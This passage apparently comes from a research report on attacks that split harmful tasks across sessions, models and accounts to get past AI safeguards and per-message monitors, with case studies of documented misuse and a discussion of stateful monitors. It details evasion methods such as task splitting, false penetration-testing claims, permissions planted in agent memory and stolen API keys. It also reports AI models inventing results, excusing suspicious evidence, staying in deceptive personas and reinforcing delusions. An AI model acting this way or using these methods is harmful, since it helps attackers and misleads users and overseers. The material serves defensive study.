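A model can also provide useful information while partly refusing. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, using 600 harmful goals in twelve areas, from exam cheating to bioterrorism. A model with its refusals removed turned each goal into five neutral questions, eight other models answered each question separately, and the first model combined the answers. Across the eight models, about 90% of the answers contained no refusal, 7% were partial refusals and 3% were outright refusals.

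GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model, yet its combined answers compared well with those of other models. DeepSeek's model refused 11% outright, and the judges tended to find its combined answers less useful. An attacker gets no information from an outright refusal but may still find the fact they need in a partial one.

Within the Qwen and Gemma model families, larger models could give the attacker more help than smaller ones. But four AI judges made these comparisons, some pairs of judges agreed poorly, and no human experts checked their judgments. The results rank the models but don't establish that any of the combined answers would work.

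Liao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect larger models to matter. Let R be the chance that k answers from a model combine into something forbidden. Let R* be the same chance if the answers came from the ideal distribution that training tries to imitate. Finally, let Δ be the average divergence between the model and that ideal for one answer, measured in nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). They prove that

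|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

With five questions and a Δ of 0.001, R must lie within 5 percentage points of R*. Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so their risk must fall in a narrower range around R*. If the training data contains the scattered pieces of a dangerous procedure, R* may be high, and a model that imitates the data very well will have a similar risk. If the pieces are missing, the theorem gives no reason to expect the risk to rise.

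In practice the bound may be too loose to help much. When Δ reaches 0.4, the bound allows a difference of 100 percentage points and so rules out nothing. A fifty-word answer exceeds that level with a divergence of only 0.01 nats per word.

### When the unguarded model improves

All of these attacks help less if the attacker's own model can already do the task. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this by replacing Qwen2.5-7B with much stronger open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the BSD biology questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refuses less than GPT-5, added 20 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and 12 to Qwen3-235B's.

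The zero uplift for Qwen3-235B may be too low. A Qwen3 model was among those whose agreement set the answer key, which partly accounts for a high score by Qwen3 alone. The researchers also spent little effort adapting the attack to these models. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5, but it had refused many of the direct questions. The uplift would probably be smaller for an attacker who used a version without refusals.

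A fixed set of questions goes out of date as a test of uplift. The 50 questions were difficult for weak models when the researchers chose them, but better open-weight models can answer most of them unaided. As long as guarded models remain more capable than open-weight ones, they will provide uplift on some harder questions, and a benchmark has to be updated to include those. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues add that a hosted service can help even an attacker who can run the same model without it. If the service runs the model a hundred times as fast, the attacker can try many more approaches in an hour.

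The results also differ by subject. On 15 cybersecurity questions, splitting gave only modest uplift, partly because the guarded models refused fewer of the direct questions, which left an attacker less reason to split them.

### Tasks that do not split

The high success rates in DecompBench and MOSAIC-Bench apply to tasks chosen because they split well. Kothamasu and colleagues built every task from a chart of separate steps, and Steinberg and Gal kept only about half of their candidate tasks. Neither result measures the share of all harmful tasks that an attacker could divide this way.

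Kothamasu and colleagues compare DecompBench with MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks drawn from benchmarks that were not designed for splitting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, splitting the MT-AgentRisk tasks reduced refusals from 54.5% to 19.5% and raised completion from 31.8% to 44.7%. On DecompBench, splitting raised the same agent's completion from zero to 68.1%. The gain was smaller on MT-AgentRisk partly because the agent already accepted many of those tasks whole. It also refused the split versions about three times as often as it did in DecompBench, which suggests that many of the fragments still looked harmful.

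Some tasks include a step that is openly dangerous however the attacker words it. In the scheme Jones and colleagues describe, the attacker gives that step to the unguarded model, which works only if that model can do it. Tasks are therefore best protected against splitting when they include a step that is both openly dangerous and too difficult for any unguarded model. As open-weight models improve, they will be able to do more of these steps.

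Liao and colleagues point out that estimating how often attackers split tasks in practice would require private usage logs from AI services, which the researchers did not have.

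## Split tasks in documented misuse

AI companies keep most usage logs private, but some publish reports on misuse they have caught. Security researchers have also found logs that attackers exposed by mistake. Both sources contain examples of split tasks, usually alongside false claims about who is asking and why.

### An espionage campaign against about 30 organizations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and traced it to a hacking group, which it named GTG-1002 and judged to be backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was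 jailbroken to become a weapon* puts the number at four.

The hackers picked the targets and left most of the remaining work to software they had built around Claude. This software divided an attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agents did not have the wider context. The software kept track of the attack and gathered results from different sessions. The DecompBench experiments used a similar arrangement.

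Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, judging by the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. According to Anthropic's shorter article on the case, people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it.

Besides splitting up the tasks, the hackers claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing a client's defenses, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Security firms do break into systems with the owner's permission, which is known as penetration testing, so the story could explain requests that would otherwise look alarming. In one example from the report, Claude spent two to six hours inside a database it had entered with stolen credentials, where it copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and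 sorted the data by its value as intelligence. That work is hard to see as harmless even in isolation, so the cover story probably mattered a lot at that stage. The case therefore doesn't show how far the hackers would have got by splitting alone.

Anthropic says little about how it caught the attackers. In its report, it attributes the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told VentureBeat that each query looked legitimate and that the pattern emerged "only in aggregate". Speed was part of that pattern, because at the attack's peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human team could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) After first detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found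 them.

### What outsiders doubted

The report drew criticism for its lack of detail. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that it contains no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organizations need to check whether the same group has attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs but did not want to release them publicly.

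Critics also questioned how much Claude had done by itself. Anthropic concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, and Murray suggests that this unreliability may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

These objections are mostly about autonomy and what defenders can learn, and they don't dispute the account of how the tasks were split. But that account is also hard to check, because Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of accounts or the number of requests that Claude refused. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company can test whether a good per-message classifier would have allowed them.

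### Logs that attackers left behind

In August 2026, Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco, provided better evidence of what attackers type. Programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a record of a user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected many of these records, along with instruction files that attackers had written for their agents. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that the attackers had accidentally exposed the material online (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*).

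Talos found no sophisticated tricks for getting past safeguards. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the system under attack, which often worked without proof. Other attackers described their work as a hacking competition or part of a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Some wrote a general permission into an agent's memory file so that it applied to every later session. Attackers also split risky work across sessions and files, which Talos judged effective. Axios reports that some attackers opened a new session partway through a task.

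In one of the logs, an unverified claim overcame the model's objection without any task splitting. The user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The user then claimed the addresses belonged to past members of a website they owned. The model accepted this, withdrew its objection, and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other sources. Such claims made the older models that Campbell and colleagues studied more likely to refuse, so models either differ in how they treat these claims or have changed.

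Task splitting was central to Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks over several months, from first scouting to lasting access, without anyone supervising the steps. It divided the work among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and fifteen written playbooks, each for one stage. No agent had the complete objective, and the instructions used neutral language. Talos found that the operators had broken into several systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that a model had refused. Talos also notes that legitimate security testers use the same class of tools, so a model that refused every such fragment would hinder their work too.

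In other logs the models did resist, but this didn't always help. One user asked for a tool to test a home network against floods of traffic, and each early request was believable on its own. Later parts of the conversation suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which could send such floods at other people. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already delivered a basic version of the tool.

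Another attacker, who wrote in Spanish, wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside Telegram. When the first model resisted, the attacker moved to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, the resulting agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. This is simpler than the two-model scheme that Jones and colleagues tested, because the uncensored model could do the whole job and the attacker didn't need to split it.

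### Fragments of malware, missiles and purchase orders

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents a much longer set of cases, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the clearest example of a split task, an Iranian user built spying software and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. The user worked through free accounts in 16 organizations and broke the projects into ordinary-looking web development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the user split the work across later, smaller sessions.

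Most of the agents in DecompBench refused whole tasks at about the same rate. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so we can't tell whether refusals fell as sharply as they did in the laboratory.

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group hid the purpose of the software and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation into weapons development.

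The third user, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, needed to disguise almost nothing. The manager used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic describes such cases as particularly hard to catch because each request seems mundane. But Claude also wrote briefings for the manager's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, and a per-message classifier that covered sanctions evasion could have flagged those.

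### Attacks that ran on other people's accounts

In the cases so far, the evidence was scattered across several sessions. In some of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, it was also recorded under the wrong name. Software usually identifies itself to an AI service with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who steals the key can send requests that appear to come from its owner, who also pays for them.

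Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took such keys from several companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, and to develop a shop for stolen payment card details. Anthropic says it detected and banned accounts linked to the group but does not say how it identified them.

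Misuse of a stolen key can be harder to detect when a monitor works by account. Suppose a company sends 99,000 ordinary requests a week and a thief adds 1,000 on the same key. A classifier flags 100 of the thief's requests and none of the company's. The violation rate would be 10% if the thief used a separate account, which is likely to attract attention, but it is 0.1% on the company's account, which could pass for a few false alarms.

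In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic counted as targets. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software alternated between keys, so no account contained the whole campaign, and the accounts that contained parts of it also had plenty of legitimate traffic from their owners. A monitor would have had to separate the activist's requests from the owners' before it could combine them across accounts.

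### A dating scam divided among people and models

The fraud section of the same report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised the apps as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas running on Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas chatting with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to continue after using up an allowance.

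The studio split the deception among three AI models and paid human workers. Claude held the conversations, another company's model suggested replies for the workers, and a third model made profile pictures. The workers handled video calls, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real too. Each AI company therefore had records of only its own part of the scheme. A flirtatious chat with an invented character is a normal product when the user knows the character is invented, and Anthropic says the deception and the money-making "were not visible from inside any exchange".

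This may be slightly too generous to the safeguards. The studio's standing instructions told the personas never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls, which is at least a hint of deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. In some of these, the user had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies what it had found. Most of the accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude. Anthropic says it often shuts down such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which don't depend on recognizing a romance scam.

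### Building blocks and job applications at OpenAI

OpenAI described the same pattern a month before the GTG-1002 report. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places much of the activity OpenAI finds in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI says its investigators therefore look at patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges.

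In one case, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for building blocks instead and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI notes that these pieces were not inherently malicious. The developer used a few accounts and returned to the same code across conversations, which looked more like a continuing project than occasional experiments.

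A group of Korean-speaking users divided their work by account. Each account had one specialty, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks on Windows servers, and many were active during the same narrow periods. The split could have been a way to hide the overall project, or it could equally have been a normal division of labor in a team where everyone had a login. OpenAI does not say which. Either way, a monitor can't tell from any single account what the team is building.

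OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given either group abilities beyond what was publicly available. The models may therefore have provided little uplift, or mainly saved the groups time. Anthropic also counts speed and scale as uplift, which is one reason its reports sound more alarming.

Fraudulent job applications are another misuse in which single requests reveal little. Many honest people also want help with job applications, and a paragraph about someone's experience with databases reads the same whether or not the applicant exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) includes a "deceptive employment scheme", and the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes supposed IT workers who used AI to try to scale up their deceptive hiring attempts.

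A company can also see only what happens on its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI reports that attackers may use different AI models at different points in an operation. Anthropic found an especially deliberate case of this in May 2026, after its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a virus. The investigation led to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm. The case also shows that a per-message classifier can help uncover a larger operation, because one blocked request prompted the investigation.

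### How far the reports can be trusted

All of these are cases that somebody caught. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found and are not typical misuse. The Talos logs come from people who left their files exposed, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Simple lies may therefore be less dominant among attackers in general than in the logs.

The publishers also have something to gain. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities the hackers exploited make Claude crucial for defense. Cisco sells security products, and Axios quotes Biasini advising companies, "Don't trust model guardrails". These interests don't make the reports false, and Anthropic's admission that fragmented requests got past its safeguards is fairly believable because it is embarrassing. The Talos logs also support the admission without relying on an AI company's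 word.

None of the reports gives the share of misuse that involves splitting tasks, or the share of all traffic that is misuse. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but that ratio can't provide a base rate without totals. The reports also don't compare attackers who split their tasks with similar attackers who didn't, so they can't show how often attackers succeeded because they split their tasks. They are also likely to miss the attackers who split tasks most successfully, because a company can't report a case if it never connects the pieces.

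## Harm from volume, repetition and long duration

In some aggregate harms, each output is already complete, unlike the pieces of a split task, which someone must later put together. The damage depends on how many outputs there are, who seems to have written them, or how long they keep reaching the same person. A monitor that looks for a hidden goal behind the requests may therefore find nothing.

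### Training a rival model on another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale.

Claude might get the same request to fix a sorting function from a programmer who needs working software or from a rival company collecting training data, and its answer would be the same. One answer is almost useless to the company, but with a few million it can train its own model to write code, use tools and reason like Claude.

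The harm is partly commercial, since the rival gets abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Anthropic also argues that the copies are dangerous because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to them. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, a filter for dangerous subjects would pass most of the training data. Anthropic gives no figures for this finding, and it has an interest in keeping rivals from copying its product.

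MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The evidence against each company was different, but none of it depended on a prompt that looked harmful. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Technical data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

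The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was much larger. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, in a letter to two US senators dated June 10, 2026, Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic counted over 151 million for May through July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added, but even if the later count includes all the earlier exchanges, about 122 million are new. Either the campaign grew quickly over the summer or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

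Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how busy an average account was:

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Alibaba, from the June letter | 45 days | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

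These averages are accurate only if every account was active for the whole period. Anthropic bans fraudulent accounts and the operators replace them, so the true daily rates per account were probably higher. But an account that sends six or even thirty requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's. The average stands out only at Alibaba's peak, and a business with many users could easily exceed that.

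Moonshot's requests were also ordinary in content, because many came from real customers. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its own Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A customer's request for help with a program was genuine, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1, and a closer reading could not have revealed what Moonshot was doing with the answer. The forwarding also harmed those customers, whose requests sometimes included passwords and company documents.

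Some distillation is easier to recognize from the text. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to each request, and that instruction made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. A per-message classifier can learn to recognize such an instruction, and Anthropic has built classifiers for attempts to extract reasoning. These classifiers cover one valuable form of distillation, but not the collection of ordinary answers.

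After Anthropic finds the accounts, it still has to work out who is behind them. Resellers known as proxy services supply many of these accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once, mixing distillation with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. It also summarizes Claude's reasoning before users see it, which makes copied answers less useful for training no matter who copies them.

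### What the accused companies and their defenders dispute

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. In July, after the US threatened sanctions following the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the US accusations lacked any actual evidence and that they amounted to a double standard because many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Shen (2026) reported the same month, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that researchers also saw a lack of evidence that Moonshot had distilled US models to build it.

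Anthropic made more detailed accusations in September, and others supported them. In a joint advisory, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from US models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

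Outsiders still can't examine the account records, which are better evidence of who sent the requests than of how the answers were used. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it is harder to establish how much they improved those models. The ministry's point about double standards concerns whether copying is wrong, a question that is awkward for Anthropic because of its own history. Fortune (2026) noted that the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. Using the fake identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic describes would be fraud even if distillation were acceptable.

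### Political posts under false names

An influence operation is a covert attempt to sway opinion, usually by people who hide who they are or who is paying them. A post in which a Kenyan sincerely praises a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices is normal political speech. But when one operator publishes fifty such posts under different names, readers overestimate how many people agree.

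One of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report was in Kenya. The operator supplied the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of exactly 50 posts. The same template, word for word, also produced marketing for retail brands. The operator told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous comments and not a coordinated campaign. A filter that checked the request could have seen this instruction, but readers of the posts could not. Marketing agencies make similar requests, though, so a filter that relied on that wording alone would flag many of them.

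In a larger case, the French advertising agency LKM Company ran about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. The agency's software sometimes rewrote one news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. A newspaper may reasonably ask for either version, but the two together show that the supposedly independent newsrooms had no views of their own and served whoever was paying.

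The sites' publication times and shared hosting exposed the network. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The agency had registered the sites' addresses within ten weeks and hosted them all on one system, which let investigators trace them to a single operator account. Much of this evidence was on the public internet, outside the AI service's own records. Anthropic's investigation in Kenya began with a tip from OpenAI, and its investigation of a Russian operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

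In its June 2025 threat report, OpenAI described an operation, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write dozens of critical comments about a Taiwanese strategy game. The operation then wrote an article claiming that the game had met with widespread backlash, using the comments as evidence. A critical comment or an article reporting players' criticism could be legitimate on its own, but here the same people had produced both.

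Other operations contained plainly false or abusive material. A Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts and a program with "fake news" in its file name to produce at least 300 invented news stories. The operators of an election platform aimed at Malaysia used Claude to help write false accusations against an opposition politician. Claude refused some of those requests, but the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. A good classifier could have caught some of this material by checking messages one at a time, so the nine cases are not all failures of per-message filtering.

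### How many people the posts reached

Anthropic rates most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One means content that stayed within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Operation | What it produced or ran | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, praise for officials | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 news sites, over 8,900 articles | Two |
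| Malaysia, election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Bangladesh, invented news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Network linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake accounts | Three |
| Central African Republic, pro-Russian radio | Daily broadcasts and posts | Four |

The number of texts an operation produced was a poor guide to its audience. Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that established state media generally reached the most people. The operation with the widest reach had a real radio station that already had listeners, and it got a higher rating than the French agency's 8,900 articles.

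A higher category doesn't prove that an operation had much influence, either. The Bangladeshi operation got a Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the channels that posted them. Reach is also easy to fake. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, and its operators could set how many artificial views to give a target. The Breakout Scale measures exposure, so even a reliable rating doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

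The low ratings partly reflect how Anthropic found the cases. It can see an operation while people are still preparing the material, and it shut several down before they could build an audience. It also can't directly see what happens to the posts after they leave its service. The nine cases therefore give little reason to think AI-written posts have swayed elections, but they don't show how well an operation would do if left alone.

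### Supportive replies to one person

The Chinese dating apps in Anthropic's report sent about 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks. They had at least 25,000 users, so each received an average of at most about 94 messages, enough for someone to become attached to a person who doesn't exist. The operators intended that deception, but a long conversation can also hurt someone when nobody intends it.

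A retired cook might tell a chatbot that a food critic's columns seem to contain hidden messages about the cook's old restaurant. The chatbot kindly replies that the columns must bring back a lot of memories and asks what the cook noticed. A week later the cook brings more examples, and the chatbot calls them interesting. By the third week it is helping to organize "the pattern", because a model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, which now includes the pattern. None of the replies threatens anyone or encourages self-harm.

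The cook may also treat each friendly reply as a new opinion in favor of the theory. But the replies aren't independent evidence, because the chatbot is mostly reflecting what the cook has told it. As an invented example of how mild agreement could add up, suppose the cook starts out 5% sure and each reply multiplies the odds in their mind by 1.05. After 60 replies they are about 50% sure, without having learned anything about the critic.

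OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks the rules after many more messages. Such an answer is harmful on its own, so a classifier that works separately from the model could catch it even if the model's training has weakened. The cook's case is different because those replies might pass the classifier too.

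OpenAI published the post on the day that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm. If so, the per-message classifier recognized the danger many times, but the system lacked an effective response to the accumulated flags. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot urged the teenager to seek help more than 100 times.

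In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was roughly 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations on its own tests. Its newer models have a safety context feature that also carries warning signs from one conversation to another, which matters when someone starts a new chat every night.

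### What studies of long conversations have measured

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user's delusion grows, and ran them with eight models. The models' replies averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how strongly they confirmed the delusion. The models offered a safety intervention in about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered none. They did worse when the user only hinted at the delusion or at a plan to cause harm.

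This test shows how several 2025 models responded to a scripted user, but not how their replies would affect a person. The script also advances the delusion no matter how the model answers, whereas a real user might begin to doubt it after a skeptical reply.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated methods to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with such potential more favorably than others, so a company that relies on complaints would probably miss many of them. The study measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, and it judged each conversation separately, so it would miss dependence that builds up across separate chats.

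The best evidence on dependence comes from an experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Across these conditions, people who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to socialize less with other people.

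But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to it more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people lonelier. Reports of delusions leave similar uncertainty about the cause. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. The long conversation would then begin as a symptom, though the replies could still make the episode worse. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar people who got different replies, but they can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot they expect to reinforce a delusion.

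### Exchanges, accounts and turns

The count that exposes one of these harms may be useless for another:

| Harm | What to count | Evidence besides the count |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit distillation | Exchanges that serve the same developer | Shared payments, repeated instructions, sudden moves to a new model |
| Influence operation | Accounts and sites that one operator controls | Shared hosting, near-identical posts, matching publication times |
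| Delusion or dependence | Turns with one person, across days and conversations | Growing certainty, distress, withdrawal from other people |

If an AI service investigated every account that sent more than 500 requests in a day, it would catch the average account at Alibaba's peak. It would miss the accounts that Moonshot used to forward requests, unless it first worked out that they belonged together. The Kenyan operator could also stay far below the limit, because a single request produced 50 posts. For influence operations, the number of requests matters less than the number of people the posts appear to come from, which the social network can usually count more easily than the AI service can.

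The retired cook might send only 60 messages in three weeks, all from one account under their own name. The service can easily connect them if it keeps the history. But a message limit low enough to flag the cook would also flag people who use a chatbot as often to practice a language or plan dinner, which can be healthy. To tell the cook from those people, a monitor has to track how the conversation changes.

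## Monitors that read a whole conversation or agent run

A monitor has to compare the latest message with earlier ones to notice a change like the cook's. A stateful monitor stores earlier requests and uses them to judge the current one. The simplest kind stores only one session. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, distinguishes attacks that are visible within one session from those that become visible only when a service links several sessions, which requires memory for each account.

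### View, cadence and score

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function. The view is the part of the trajectory that the monitor reads, such as the latest message, all the user's requests, or everything including tool results. The cadence is how often the monitor gives a verdict. For example, a monitor that runs only after the agent's messages can't flag a user's request. The scoring function turns the view into a number, and the monitor raises a flag the first time that number reaches a threshold.

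Many monitors are prompted language models, so the prompt mostly determines what they score. A content-framed monitor rates how malicious the requests look together, while an action-framed monitor reads the same conversation but rates the agent's latest action.

Monitors that read more context must process more tokens. In a run of 30 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes 3,000 tokens. One that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes 100 + 200 + … + 3,000 = 46,500 tokens, over fifteen times as many.

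### Judging the requests again at every turn

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed the sequential monitor, a lightweight defense against split tasks. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, the monitor reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal, and stops the session once that probability passes a threshold. It does not read the agent's answers.

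In the detective-novel example, the monitor might estimate the probability at 2% when the reader asks who stayed after dinner. When the reader then asks who is left-handed, the monitor evaluates both questions together and raises its estimate to 15%. The question about Latin raises the estimate to 80%, and the conversation stops there if the threshold is 50%. A per-message classifier would have scored the third question about the same as the first.

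Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on their own dataset, DecomposedHarm. They made it by splitting tasks adapted from AgentHarm, an earlier collection of harmful tasks for agents. The part that Pramod and colleagues reused has 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks, and a typical harmful task has seven requests. Each harmful task has a mark at the request where the goal becomes achievable, which is the last request in 479 of the 582. A flag at or before the mark counts as a success, so a monitor gets full credit for stopping a harmful task at its first request.

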